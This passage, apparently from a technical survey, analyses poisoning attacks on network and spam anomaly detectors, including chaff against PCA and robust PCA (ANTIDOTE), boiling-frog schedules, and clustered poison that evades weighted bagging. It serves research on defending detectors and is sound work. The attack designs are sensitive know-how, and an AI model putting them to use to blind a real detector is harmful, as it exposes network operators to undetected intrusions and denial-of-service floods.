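Real traffic also has small fluctuations in every cell, so it is never exactly low-rank plus sparse. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2010) proved in *Stable Principal Component Pursuit* that a relaxed version of the decomposition tolerates this noise, with an error proportional to the noise level.

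### Outlier Pursuit

An attack that changes traffic on many links at once may corrupt a whole row of the table. Xu, Caramanis and Sanghavi (2010), in *Robust PCA via Outlier Pursuit*, designed a method for this case. With one row per interval, it solves

minimize ‖L‖\* + λ Σᵢ ‖Cᵢ‖ subject to L + C = Y

where ‖Cᵢ‖ is the length of row i of C. Once a row is nonzero, spreading the same length over more links costs nothing extra, so the method tends to set entire rows aside.

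Its guarantee does not require random locations. Let γ be the fraction of corrupted intervals and r the rank of the normal traffic. Outlier Pursuit recovers the normal subspace exactly if

γ/(1 − γ) ≤ 9/(121μr)

and it also identifies every corrupted interval that lies outside that subspace. The attacker can choose both the intervals and their contents. The operator needs an upper limit on the number of corrupted intervals to set λ, but does not need to know r.

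With r = 4 and μ = 1, the guarantee holds only if γ is at most 1.8%, which is 18 intervals, or three hours, in a week of Abilene data. The theorem for noisy data has a smaller constant and allows only two intervals. Outlier Pursuit may tolerate more in practice, but Xu and colleagues show that without further assumptions about the normal data, no algorithm can reliably separate normal from corrupted records once γ reaches 1/(r + 1), or 20% for r = 4. At that point, the corrupted records can form a component with as much support as a genuine one.

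Outlier Pursuit also becomes slow on wide data, because the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of measurements. *Thresholding based Efficient Outlier Robust PCA* (2017) presents a faster alternative.

### Tests on recorded traffic

Abdelkefi, Jiang and colleagues (2010), in *Robust Traffic Anomaly Detection with Principal Component Pursuit*, compared PCP with PCA and the Karhunen-Loève expansion on traffic from Uninett, the Norwegian research network. They counted flows every five minutes on the nine links of Uninett's largest router. The data contained real and injected anomalies. At a false positive rate of 21%, PCP detected 100% of the anomalies, PCA 61% and the Karhunen-Loève expansion 55%.

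PCP's advantage is large, but at five-minute intervals a 21% false positive rate means about 60 false alarms per link each day if it applies to each link separately. The researchers identified the anomalies by eye and with existing detection methods, so anomalies that all of these missed would not count as misses for PCP. They did not vary the amount of contamination. Their clearest evidence about contamination is an example in which large anomalies on one link caused PCA and the Karhunen-Loève expansion, but not PCP, to raise false alarms on another link at the same times.

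Mardani, Mateos and Giannakis (2013), in *Recovery of Low-Rank Plus Compressed Sparse Matrices*, added information about routing. An anomaly in one flow appears on every link along its path, so a table of link anomalies is less sparse than a table of flow anomalies. With rows for intervals, their model is

Y = X + ARᵀ

where X is low-rank normal traffic on the links and A contains the anomalies in each flow. The routing matrix R has a 1 wherever a flow crosses a link and a 0 elsewhere. An anomaly on a three-link path then takes up one cell of A per interval instead of three, and its position shows which flow is responsible. PCA gives no such direct answer. Ringberg and colleagues found that the usual method of tracing alarms blamed a single router for 70% of those on Geant.

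The extra detail makes the problem harder because there are more flows than links, so different flow anomalies can produce the same link traffic. Mardani and colleagues proved conditions for exact recovery but acknowledged that network traffic may violate them.

The first version of the paper, *Recovery of Low-Rank Plus Compressed Sparse Matrices* (2012), describes a test on three weeks of traffic from Internet2, a US research network with 41 links and 121 flows. The method had a better ROC curve than PCA. But there was no independent record of the anomalies, so the researchers estimated the "true" ones from the flow measurements. They also modeled those measurements as low-rank plus sparse, which probably favored their method.

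In *Dynamic Anomalography* (2013), the same researchers developed a version that updates its model as measurements arrive. It can handle missing link counts and slow changes in routing, and it gives older traffic exponentially less weight. The weighting helps it follow legitimate changes but also gives recent chaff more influence.

*Robust PCA for Anomaly Detection in Cyber Networks* (Paffenroth, Kay and Servi, 2018) applied the decomposition to individual packets. Its data came from a public recording of staged attacks that MIT Lincoln Laboratory prepared for DARPA, the US defense research agency. The paper described each of 8,322 packets with 94 features, mostly yes-or-no indicators for addresses, ports and protocols. The attack had three phases: scanning for active addresses, searching for a vulnerable program, and exploiting that program.

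They learned the normal subspace from traffic recorded before the first stage and chose λ by its performance on the first two stages. The usual λ of 0.011 gave too few components and flagged many normal packets, while ordinary PCA missed most of the attack packets in the first two stages and many in the third. A λ of 0.157 did better than both, even in the third stage, which was not used to choose it. The result supports using the decomposition for detection, but it doesn't test resistance to poisoning, because the subspace came from traffic before the attacks. It also weakens the claim that PCP needs no tuning, since the best λ was about 14 times the usual value.

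Recorded traffic can show that a detector is fragile, as the Geant outages did, but it is much weaker evidence that a detector can resist poisoning. Outages and scans are usually short, as a sparse S requires, but an attacker can keep adding chaff for a long time.

### Chaff that lasts long enough to look normal

Suppose an attacker adds a units of chaff to a flow that crosses k links, and keeps this up for m intervals. The chaff fills mk cells, but they all follow the same pattern, so it has rank 1. Treating it as an anomaly costs λamk. Treating it as normal traffic adds at most a√(mk) to the nuclear norm. The second option is cheaper whenever

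mk > 1/λ²

The true split then cannot be the solution, and PCP must assign at least some of the chaff to L. The volume a cancels out, so in this idealized model even low-volume chaff has this effect if it lasts. Overlap with normal traffic can lower the threshold further, which is why chaff in just four cells was enough in the small example.

The table applies the formula to two kinds of data. The doubled λ is the setting that Abdelkefi and colleagues used.

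| Data and setting | λ | Equal cells needed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene week, usual λ | 0.031 | over 1,008 | Three-link flow for just over 56 hours |
| Abilene week, doubled λ | 0.063 | over 252 | Three-link flow for just over 14 hours |
| DARPA packets, tuned λ | 0.157 | over 40 | Seven identical packets with six nonzero features each |

Raising λ increases the penalty on anomalies, which makes it easier for poisoned data to be absorbed into the model of normal traffic. Paffenroth and colleagues needed a high λ to avoid flagging normal packets, so the setting that worked best on clean training data could make the detector easier to poison. Their version also tolerates small errors and limits the rank, so seven packets is only a rough estimate.

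Routing information makes this attack harder. In the model of Mardani and colleagues, chaff that lasts m intervals on one flow fills only m cells of the anomaly matrix A, however many links it crosses. At the same λ, chaff on a flow that crosses k links must last k² times as long before its penalty is lower as normal traffic than as an anomaly. For a three-link flow, that is nine times as long. However, the model assumes that anomalies are sporadic and short, and a patient attacker can violate that assumption.

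The same thing happened without an attacker when Candès and colleagues used PCP to separate moving people from the background in 200 frames of airport video. People who walked through the scene appeared in S, but one person who stood still throughout became part of the background. In a network, it is often correct to absorb a persistent change into the normal model, such as steady traffic from a new customer. But an operator cannot tell from the traffic table alone whether that traffic comes from a new customer or from an attacker sending it as chaff.

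## Simulated attacks on a robust PCA traffic detector

In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) simulated poisoning attacks by adding chaff to traffic from the Abilene network. They attacked both the PCA subspace detector and ANTIDOTE, the robust replacement they had built for it. At any given volume of chaff, attacks got past ANTIDOTE about half as often as they got past PCA. But the team had designed its most sophisticated chaff to fool PCA, and it left open what chaff designed to fool ANTIDOTE could do. Nelson's thesis contains the full evaluation.

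### What the attacker knows

The attacker plans a denial-of-service (DoS) attack, a flood of traffic meant to overwhelm its target. The flood has to cross a backbone network from one city to another without raising an alarm. In the week before, while the operator records the next training set, the attacker sends extra traffic, called chaff, along the same flow. He controls some customers' machines, or a router, where the flow enters the network. He can only add traffic, not delay or drop other people's. He does not falsify the counts that routers report, because a mismatch with the neighboring routers' counts could expose him.

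Nelson compared attackers with three levels of knowledge. An attacker who knows nothing about the traffic sends chaff at random, in effect flipping a coin in each five-minute interval to decide whether to add θ units or none.

An attacker with local knowledge can read the traffic on his own entry link, and he adds chaff when the link is already busy. Under a rule named Add-More-If-Bigger, the chaff in interval t is

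a(t) = (max{0, x(t) − α})^θ

where x(t) is the traffic on the link, α is typically its average, and θ sets the intensity. If θ is 1.5, an interval 4 units above average gets 8 units of chaff, and one 25 units above average gets 125. The rule therefore stretches existing peaks, which adds more variance than the same volume spread evenly.

An attacker with global knowledge sees every link, including its future traffic, and can inject chaff anywhere. No real attacker could do this, but the case indicates how much harm extra variance can do. He chooses his chaff by solving

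maximize ‖(X + A)R_q‖² subject to ΣA ≤ θ and A ≥ 0

Here X is the centered table of link traffic and A is the table of chaff, with one cell for each interval and link. R_q has a 1 for every link that the target flow q crosses and a 0 elsewhere, and θ is now the total budget. Nelson derived this problem by simplifying a harder one, finding the chaff that hides the largest possible attack. The simplification assumes that normal traffic varies equally in K directions and not at all in the others, which he admits is untrue of real networks.

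The solution to the simplified problem is to put all the chaff on the target flow's own links, rather than to poison a large flow that dominates the principal components and then attack along a smaller one that shares its links. A local attacker is therefore already in the right place but lacks information about timing.

The objective is a sum of squares, so it favors large amounts of chaff in few intervals. To maximize it exactly, the attacker would spend the whole budget in the single interval when the target's links are busiest. Such concentrated chaff is very effective at distorting a variance, but it is also the kind that robust statistics handle best.

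### Replacing the variance with the MAD

Ordinary PCA looks for the direction in which the data have the largest standard deviation. Projection pursuit generalizes this to any measure of spread S. It looks for the direction v of length 1 that maximizes

S{ vᵀ(y₁ − c), …, vᵀ(yₙ − c) }

where y₁ to yₙ are the rows of the traffic table and c is their center. ANTIDOTE uses the rescaled MAD for S and the spatial median for c. (The spatial median is another name for the geometric median.) Nelson cites a result by Li and Chen that such an estimator has the same breakdown point as its measure of spread, which for the MAD is 50%.

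There is another way to make PCA robust, which is to compute a robust covariance matrix, such as the MCD, and take its principal components. Projection pursuit avoids estimating the whole matrix, but it creates a computational problem. The direction with the largest variance is an eigenvector, which software can compute exactly, while no comparably efficient method finds the direction with the largest MAD. Croux, Filzmoser and Oliveira (2007), in *Algorithms for Projection*, developed an approximate search, PCA-GRID, which works as follows:

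1. Subtract the spatial median from every row.
2. Start with a candidate direction w, such as the axis of the first link.
3. Take each link's axis e in turn and form the mixtures cos(φ)·w + sin(φ)·e, for G + 1 evenly spaced angles φ between −90° and 90°. Project the data onto each mixture and keep the one with the largest MAD.
4. Repeat step 3 with half the range of angles, then a quarter, and so on, to refine the candidate.
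5. Remove the part of the data that lies along the final direction. This is called deflation. Then search what remains for the next direction, until there are K of them.

The hypothetical two-link network shows the effect. Normal traffic again has a variance of 100 on link A and 10 on link B, the two are uncorrelated, and K = 1. The attacker sends 120 units of chaff over B in a randomly chosen tenth of the intervals. The table gives the spread of the poisoned data in several directions.

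| Angle from A towards B | Standard deviation | Rescaled MAD |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (link A) | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 13° | 12.7 | 11.1 |
| 45° | 26.5 | 8.5 |
| 90° (link B) | 36.1 | 3.6 |

Ordinary PCA picks the direction of link B, so a later attack on B leaves no residual. With G = 4, the grid search first compares directions 45° apart and keeps 0°, the direction of link A. The next round includes 22.5°, which does slightly better, and finer rounds settle near 13°. Equal angles on the other side of A do equally well. With the 13° direction as the component, 97% of the length of an attack on B remains in the residual.

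This attacker would do better by sending half as much chaff in the same intervals. With 60 units instead of 120, the direction with the largest MAD is about 19° from A. Chaff in a tenth of the intervals can raise the MAD by at most 14%, and larger chaff gets close to that limit at a smaller tilt.

Nelson attributes the method's robustness to the quantity it maximizes, the MAD, and not to the grid search, which only approximates the maximum. A different search for the direction with the largest MAD would provide the same protection. The choice of search still mattered somewhat in practice. Nelson tried several projection-pursuit methods and kept PCA-GRID because it withstood his attacks best. He then reported results on those same attacks, which probably makes the method look slightly better than it is.

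### The Laplace threshold

ANTIDOTE also needs a threshold that poison cannot easily move. Because the Q-statistic suited PCA-GRID's residuals badly, Nelson fitted a Laplace distribution to the squared residual lengths of the training intervals and used its 1 − β quantile:

threshold = median + (MAD / ln 2) · ln(1/(2β))

Dividing the MAD by ln 2 gives the scale parameter of a Laplace distribution. At β = 0.1%, the threshold is 9.0 MADs above the median, compared with 4.6 for a Gaussian distribution fitted in the same way.

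The Laplace distribution's heavier tail reduces false alarms, but the resistance to poisoning comes from the median and the MAD. A Gaussian threshold fitted with them would have the same breakdown point. The Laplace distribution is symmetric, so it is only a rough model of squared lengths, which are never negative and usually skewed. The justification for using it is empirical, since the Laplace threshold fell in a sensible place on histograms of the residuals for both detectors.

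### One week of poisoning

The Abilene recording ran from March to September 2004 and provided 24 weeks of data, each with 2,016 five-minute intervals. The network had 12 nodes, two of them in Atlanta, and 144 flows, counting those that entered and left at the same node. The detector's input had 54 columns of link traffic: one for each direction of the 15 links between nodes, plus one entry link and one exit link per node.

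Nelson trained the detectors on the 20th week, with chaff added, and tested them on the 21st. To simulate an attack, he replaced one flow's traffic in one interval with a fixed volume, 1.5 times the cutoff that Lakhina and colleagues had used for anomalies. He did this for every flow in every interval, for a total of 290,304 attacks per test. He poisoned each flow in a separate trial and averaged the results. He measured the volume of chaff as the percentage by which it raised average traffic on the poisoned flow's links.

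Without chaff, PCA missed 3.67% of the attacks. Chaff that raised traffic by 10% increased the miss rate to 28% for attackers with local knowledge and 38% for those with global knowledge. Random chaff did the least harm. When attackers with global knowledge raised traffic by 30%, PCA missed about 90% of attacks, though an increase of that size might itself attract attention.

The team's first results, reported in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008), were similar. Local chaff that raised traffic by 4% doubled the false negative rate, and chaff that raised traffic by 10% increased the rate from 4% to 24%. The team also tried using more principal components, but this did not help. This makes sense, because each extra component enlarges the normal subspace and can let it capture more of the chaff.

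ANTIDOTE's false negative rate was about half of PCA's at any given level of chaff. For an attacker with local knowledge who adds 10% more traffic, that implies roughly one attack in seven would go undetected, instead of more than one in four. Those odds would still not deter an attacker who can try several times.

AUC does not depend on the detection threshold, so the ROC curves separate the effect of the subspace from that of the threshold. PCA's average AUC fell quickly as local chaff increased, and beyond 20% it approached ½, which is no better than guessing. At 20% chaff, no threshold would have made PCA a good detector. ANTIDOTE's average AUC was slightly lower than PCA's on clean data but already higher at 5% chaff, and it stayed fairly stable as chaff increased. The more robust subspace must therefore account for much of ANTIDOTE's gain.

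Averages over 144 flows could hide a few on which ANTIDOTE did badly, so Nelson compared the detectors flow by flow at 10% chaff. ANTIDOTE had the higher AUC on most flows, often by a wide margin. Where PCA was ahead, both detectors were close to perfect. Even on clean data, PCA had a blind spot on the two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles that PCA-GRID did not have. One flow at Washington remained moderately vulnerable under both methods.

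All the attacks had the same size, so the 28% rate applies only to attacks of that size. Larger ones would stand out more. Nelson acknowledges another drawback, which is that the same volume may be extraordinary on a quiet flow but unremarkable on a busy one. He kept the method because it allowed comparison with earlier work and because both detectors faced the same attacks. The comparison between the detectors is therefore more reliable than either rate by itself.

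He also chose the two test weeks because PCA had its lowest false negative rates then. This makes the comparison fairer to PCA, since ANTIDOTE could not do better merely because PCA performed unusually badly in those weeks. But it also makes the clean rate of 3.67% a best case.

The false positive rates are probably too low as well. Nelson had no record of which intervals were normal, so Nelson fitted a smooth trend to each flow and left out the 1% of intervals that departed from it most. Some of those were presumably anomalies, but others were unusual legitimate traffic, which tends to cause false alarms.

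### Why random chaff kept working

The attackers ranked differently against ANTIDOTE. The attacker with global knowledge, the most damaging against PCA, became the least effective. Random chaff, the weakest against PCA, remained "equally effective", according to Nelson. He explains that the coin flips shift about half of the intervals by a constant amount, leaving two clusters of similar size. Subspace methods cannot easily distinguish the original cluster from the shifted one.

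The two-link network example shows the difference clearly. In both poisoned rows of the next table, the attacker sends an average of 12 units of chaff per interval over link B. The spread along link A is 10 by either measure.

| Chaff on B | Standard deviation along B | Rescaled MAD along B | PCA's first component | First component by MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 3.2 | A | A |
| 120 units in a tenth of the intervals | 36.1 | 3.6 | B | 13° from A |
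| 24 units in half of the intervals | 12.4 | 17.8 | B | B |

For a given volume, chaff produces more variance when it is concentrated in fewer intervals, so an attacker who optimizes against PCA will concentrate it. This hardly changes the MAD. But when half of the intervals shift by 24 units, the median falls between the two clusters, about 12 units from every interval, and the rescaled MAD exceeds the standard deviation. Link B then becomes the robust detector's normal direction.

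This follows from the breakdown point. Random chaff alters about half of the intervals, the limit of the MAD's guarantee. Local chaff can alter nearly as many, since a link is above its average about half the time, but most of those intervals get little chaff and a few get a great deal. Global chaff is the most concentrated in a few extreme intervals. In Nelson's plot of one such attack, some poisoned intervals were too extreme to fit in the picture, and PCA-GRID's first component rotated only slightly.

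The two-link example exaggerates the danger because it has only one normal component and a lot of chaff relative to the ordinary variation on B. On Abilene, random chaff affected ANTIDOTE much less than informed chaff affected PCA. But random chaff requires no knowledge of the network and no optimization, so its relative success suggests that an attacker who knew about the MAD could do better than any of the three attackers in the study.

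### Poisoning over many weeks

A sudden rise in traffic may alert the operator before the attack begins, so a patient attacker adds slightly more chaff each week. The team named this strategy boiling frog, after the folk tale about a frog in slowly heated water. Each week's detector learns from the previous week's traffic, after the operator removes every interval that the previous detector flagged.

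Nelson ran this test on simulated traffic. For each flow, he fitted daily and weekly cycles to the Abilene data, using waves with periods from an hour and a half to seven days. He then added Gaussian noise in normal intervals and exponentially distributed surges at random times, keeping the traffic within each link's capacity. The simulated traffic repeats the same statistical pattern every week and does not drift.

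He tried four rates of weekly growth, each with Add-More-If-Bigger chaff.

| Weekly growth | PCA: attacks missed | PCA: chaff rejected | ANTIDOTE: attacks missed | ANTIDOTE: chaff rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Rises slowly over many weeks | About 5% | Under 20% after ten weeks | About 9% |
| 2% | Over 50% after ten weeks | About 5% | Under 20% after ten weeks | About 9% |
| 5% | 50% after three weeks | About 5% | Peaks within a few weeks, then falls | Increases over time |
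| 15% | Over 70% after three weeks | High at first, about 5% after a month | Peaks within a few weeks, then falls | Increases over time |

With PCA, poisoning makes further poisoning easier because the detector lets most of the chaff into the next training set, and the detector trained on that set accepts even more. At 15% growth, PCA rejected a good deal of chaff in the first weeks, but within a month its rejection rate had dropped to that of the slower schedules.

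With ANTIDOTE, fast growth had the opposite result. The subspace moved so little that the growing chaff stood out more each week. The detector flagged more of it, the operator's filter removed it, and the next training set was cleaner, so the attacker lost his earlier gains. Growth of 1% or 2% avoided this reversal, and evasion was still rising slowly after ten weeks, although it seemed to level off eventually.

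This recovery depends on both the filter's deletions and the robust subspace's tolerance of poisoned data. The robust subspace clearly matters, because PCA had the same filter and could not benefit from it. The test did not measure how ANTIDOTE would perform over many weeks without the filter.

Spreading the attack over several weeks saves less chaff than it first appears to. Nelson compares three weeks of 5% growth with a one-week attack, which needs an immediate rise of about 18% to make PCA miss half of the attacks. He defines the growth rate as the weekly increase in average traffic on the attacked links, so three weeks of 5% compound to 15.8%, and the attacker sends more chaff in total than in a one-week attack. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, a short account from the same project, describes the slow attacks as significantly reducing the volume of chaff,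 which fits the weekly increases better than the total. The main advantage of the slow attack is that traffic rises less sharply in any one week. The 5% and 18% figures also come from different data, one from real traffic and the other from simulated traffic.

The attacks used simulated traffic because the real Abilene data changed so much over the six months that PCA often performed poorly from one week to the next even without poison. Nelson argues that stationary data is the easiest case for PCA, so an attack that succeeds there should also succeed on real traffic. This is reasonable, but a defense that works on stationary data may still fail on real traffic. ANTIDOTE may resist slow chaff when nothing else is changing but fail when the chaff is mixed with genuine growth. It may also flag a new customer's traffic week after week, so that the filter keeps deleting the evidence that normal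 behavior has changed. Simulated traffic without drift cannot show how often either would happen.

### Attacks outside the study

Nelson left the worst-case attack on ANTIDOTE as an open question, but he thought it unlikely that poisoning could completely ruin the detector, because it uses robust estimators. That confidence is hard to justify by the breakdown point alone, since his threat model doesn't prevent an attacker from sending chaff in more than half of the intervals. The only attacker in the study who sends chaff from several cities at once is the unrealistic one with global knowledge. Joseph and colleagues still described the robust detector as resilient to poisoning when they retold the case study in 2019.

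Later researchers have studied more powerful attackers. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Subspace Learning*, Li, Lai and Cui (2019) considered an attacker who sees the entire data table and can then change every cell, within a limit on the total size of the changes. They derived the changes that rotate the learned subspace furthest, which depend on that limit and on the singular values of the original table. A breakdown point guarantees nothing against this attacker, but such an attacker is far stronger than one who can only add traffic to one flow.

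Slow poisoning has had mixed success against other kinds of detectors. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tried it on autoencoders that monitor industrial plants and keep retraining on new data. They could not get these detectors to accept large attacks without raising an alert during the poisoning. According to Ozbek and colleagues, most research on poisoned industrial detectors has concerned this kind of continuous retraining and does not fully cover contamination of a fixed training set.

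In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020) looked for ways to make such detectors harder to poison. Lowering the alarm threshold helped, though lowering it too far would cause false alarms. Giving the model longer sequences of readings also seemed to help. They also ran two detectors in parallel, one on short sequences and one on long ones, and raised an alarm if either detected an anomaly. The pair resisted poisoning better than either detector alone, because the attacker had to find poison that misled both models at once.

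## Simulated attacks on bagging and random subspace ensembles

Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai got varied models by building two different detectors. Bagging takes less effort because it trains many copies of one kind of model on different random samples of the training set. How much this helps depends mainly on the sample size. Simulated attacks show a real gain even when almost every sample contains poison, but proving a gain requires that each training record be used to train only a few of the models.

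### Three ways to build an ensemble

Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, works as follows:

1. Draw n records at random from the n training records, with replacement. Some records appear several times in this bootstrap sample and others not at all.
2. Train a model on the sample.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until there are m models.
4. Score each new record with all m models, and either average the scores or take a majority vote.

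Some versions draw fewer than n records in step 1.

Weighted bagging gives each record its own probability of entering a sample, with lower probabilities for records that look like outliers. In *Ensembles of One Class Support Vector Machines*, Shieh and Kamm proposed it for one-class SVMs, which can overfit noisy data. They took the probabilities from a kernel density estimate, which measures how crowded the data are around each record.

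The random subspace method varies the features instead. Every model trains on all n records but uses only a random subset of the measurements.

### How often a sample is clean

If 20 of 1,000 training records are poisoned, each draw avoids the poison with probability 0.98, and a sample of s records is clean with probability 0.98^s. A full-size sample has about a two in a billion chance of being clean. It typically contains between 11 and 29 poisoned records, and the average is 20, the same as in the original data, so bagging with full-size samples doesn't dilute the poison. But a sample of 30 records is clean about 55% of the time.

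| Poisoned share ε | Clean samples of 1,000 | Clean samples of 30 | Largest sample size with a clean majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37% | 97% | 692 |
| 1% | 0.004% | 74% | 68 |
| 2% | almost none | 55% | 34 |
| 5% | almost none | 21% | 13 |
| 10% | almost none | 4% | 6 |

The limit in the last column is roughly 0.69/ε, so collecting ten times as much data does not change it if the attacker's share of the data stays the same.

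Small samples are useful only if the model can learn from them. A median and a MAD can be estimated from 30 records. A covariance matrix for the 41 Abilene links needs about 200, and most samples of that size are clean (free of poisoned records) only if the poisoned fraction ε is below about 0.35%. The isolation forest, an ensemble of random trees, usually trains each tree on 256 records, and at 1% poison only 8% of such samples are clean.

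Nelson, Biggio and Laskov (2011), in *Microbagging Estimators*, reduced the sample size to two. Their classifier combines the widest-margin boundaries between all possible pairs of training points. If 10% of the training points were poisoned, about 81% of randomly chosen pairs would be clean. The method needs labeled examples because each boundary separates two classes.

### Averages and votes

Clean samples help only if poisoned models cannot outweigh clean ones. Suppose normal records follow a standard normal distribution and every poisoned record has the value 1,000. Each model computes the mean and standard deviation of 30 records and scores a new record by how many standard deviations it lies from that mean. The alarm threshold is 3.

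A model trained on a clean sample gives an attack at 10 a score of about 10. One poisoned record in the sample raises the mean to 33 and the standard deviation to about 180, which lowers the attack's score to 0.13. The table does not account for chance differences between clean samples.

| Poisoned share | Value of later attack | Average score | Models that raise an alarm | Alarm by average? | Alarm by vote? |
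|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 2.3 | 55% | No | Yes |
| 2% | 10 | 5.5 | 55% | Yes | Yes |
| 3% | 4 | 1.7 | 40% | No | No |
| 3% | 10 | 4.1 | 40% | Yes | No |

One detector trained on all 1,000 records would give each of these attacks a score below 0.2, so both ensembles do much better. The vote catches the weaker attack until half the samples are poisoned, then fails abruptly. The average misses the weaker attack but still catches the stronger one when 60% of the models are poisoned.

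The average works here only because a score cannot fall below zero. If each model's score were the plain distance from its mean, not divided by the spread, the poisoned models could produce enormous scores. At 2% poison, a normal record at 0 would then get an average distance of 20. An attacker can cause false alarms with very few poisoned models when the ensemble averages unbounded scores, whereas a vote counts each model only once.

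Voting over full-size bootstrap samples does not help in this example, even against a single poisoned record, because that record appears in 63% of the samples and ruins the models trained on them. The number of models also matters when the expected clean majority is small. If 55% of samples are clean on average, most of the models are clean only about 75% of the time with 51 models, but 98% of the time with 501.

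### Tests on a spam filter and a web intrusion detector

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2011), in *Bagging classifiers for fighting poisoning attacks in adversarial classification tasks*, tested full-size bagging and weighted bagging against poisoning attacks. They argued that poisoned records are a kind of outlier, because they have to differ from the other records in their class to mislead a model, and because each one needs a large effect, since an attacker usually controls only a small part of the training data. Earlier work had found that bagging evens out the influence of individual records, so it should weaken poison too.

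The argument that poison has a negligible effect when it resembles the rest of its class holds for many attacks, but not all. Poison at the exact center of the data can sharply raise the MCD detector's false positive rate.

Their first target was a text classifier that several spam filters use, including SpamAssassin. They trained it on 10,000 emails from a public collection and tested it on another 65,419. The features were 20,000 words, each either present or absent. The attack, from *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, aims to cause false positives. The attacker adds words typical of legitimate mail to spam messages. When users report these messages as spam, the filter learns to associate those words with spam. Biggio and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew every legitimate word in the training set and added about 5,000 of them,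 chosen at random, to each message. When these messages made up 20% of the training set, the single classifier became useless.

The second target was an anomaly detector for queries to a web application at the researchers' university. It used a hidden Markov model, which assigns a probability to each sequence of symbols. Legitimate queries should get high probabilities and intrusions low ones. The data contained 69,001 queries from eight months, including 296 intrusions. The first 10,000 legitimate queries formed the training set.

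Adding random sequences or real intrusions to this training set did little damage, so the researchers built queries entirely from pairs of adjacent symbols that never occur in legitimate traffic but may occur in intrusions. This poison was so effective that they tested it only in amounts up to 2% of the training set.

| | Spam filter | Web intrusion detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's aim | Legitimate mail blocked | Intrusions missed |
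| Poisoned share | 0 to 20% | 0 to 2% |
| Models per ensemble | 3, 5, 10, 20 or 50 | 3, 5, 10 or 20 |
| Combination | Average | Average |
| Performance measure | Average share of spam caught at false positive rates up to 10% | Average share of intrusions caught at false positive rates up to 1% |

Without poison, the ensembles did only slightly better than the single models. Under attack, bagging clearly outperformed them on both tasks, and weighted bagging did better still. On spam, the advantage was clearest at around 8% to 10% poison, where the single classifier was already performing badly.

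Almost none of the bootstrap samples can have been clean at these poison levels, so something else must explain the gain. Biggio and colleagues suggest that averaging removes errors that vary from model to model but leaves errors that all the models share. This would explain why larger ensembles helped against the spam attack, which used randomly chosen words, but made little difference for the web detector. In the web test, averaging might also have helped even if all the hidden Markov models had used the same data, because the training of each one began from random values.

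The researchers averaged the outputs and did not test voting or much smaller samples. They also did not design any poisoning attacks against the ensembles. They called the study preliminary, which seems right.

### Where weighting fails

Weighted bagging depends on the density estimate, and therefore on γ, which sets the width of the Gaussian kernel. Adding 5,000 words to a spam message changes about 5,000 of its features from 0 to 1, so the squared distance between the original and poisoned messages is about 5,000. With γ = 0.001, their kernel similarity is 0.7%, and the poisoned message looks isolated. At this setting, poison did not reduce the ensemble's performance. With γ = 0.000001, the similarity is 99.5%, and weighted bagging performed about the same as ordinary bagging. The default γ, 0.00005, gives a similarity of 78%.

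The best γ therefore depends on the attack, which an operator does not know in advance. Weighting can also reduce performance on clean data, because the samples no longer represent normal behavior if the probabilities vary widely among normal records.

The attack in the spam test was an easy case for a density estimate because each poisoned message got its own random set of words, which put it far from the other poisoned messages and from ordinary spam. An attacker could instead make the poisoned messages nearly identical, so that they form a dense cluster and do not look isolated.

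The weighting formula shows how much this helps. All records start with a weight of 1/n. Each round adds log(f/g) to a record's weight, where f is the estimated density at the record and g is the same estimate with that record left out. The ratio is large for an isolated record because most of the density at its position comes from the record itself. At the end, the algorithm inverts the weights, so isolated records get low probabilities. The table shows the result after one round with 1,000 records. A record's total similarity is the sum of its similarities to all records, including its similarity of 1 to itself.

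| Record | Total similarity | Weight after one round | Chance of selection, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, in a crowded region | 200 | 0.006 | 1 |
| Normal, in a sparse region | 5 | 0.224 | 1/37 |
| Poisoned, isolated | 1.01 | 4.6 | 1/768 |
| Poisoned, one of 20 identical copies | 20 | 0.052 | 1/9 |

Weighting almost eliminates the isolated poisoned record from the samples. But each of the 20 copies is about four times as likely to enter a sample as the rare normal record, so the ensemble learns the attack better than unusual legitimate traffic.

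Biggio and colleagues discuss another way around the defense, in which a spammer adds only a few legitimate words to each message so that the poison hardly stands out. They expect that the spammer would then have to control a much larger share of the training data, which may not be feasible. That is plausible for spam, where each added word does a little damage. They did not test an attack that uses a cluster of copies, which needs no such increase.

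### Varying the features or the learning rate

The best-known security experiments on random subspaces test evasion rather than poisoning. In *Multiple classifier systems under attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010) trained spam classifiers on untouched data and then altered the messages to be classified. They wanted to know whether bagging and random subspaces spread a linear classifier's weights more evenly over its features, so that a spammer would have to change more words to get a message through.

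In the experiments the three researchers published that year, bagging made both of their text classifiers, a logistic regression and an SVM, harder to evade. Random subspaces slightly helped the logistic regression but did not help the SVM against the strongest attack. When the features were instead the outcomes of 549 of SpamAssassin's built-in tests, a few of which are far more informative than the rest, random subspaces usually helped and bagging did not.

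Random subspaces protect less against poisoning than bagging does, because every model still trains on every poisoned record. A model is unaffected only if its subset leaves out the poisoned features. Suppose each model uses 12 of the 41 Abilene links, and an attacker sends chaff along a flow that crosses three links. About 34% of the models use none of those links, so the chaff does not affect them. But the later attack travels over the same three links, so the only models that could detect it are those that trained on the chaff.

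*Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings*, by Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González, combines two classifiers of handwritten digits that learn from a stream of examples at different speeds. One had a learning rate of 0.1 and the other 0.0001. The fast classifier follows genuine changes, while the slow one barely reacts to a burst of poison. Normally the fast classifier had 92% of the weight in the combined output. When poison made up 17% of the stream, the fast classifier's weight gradually dropped to 8%, and the combination made fewer errors than the fast classifier alone.

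The system set those weights by testing both classifiers on 200 examples known to be clean. An anomaly detector's operator may not have such a set. An operator who has one could also use it to protect the alarm threshold. A slow enough attack would move both models.

### One-class ensembles on contaminated data

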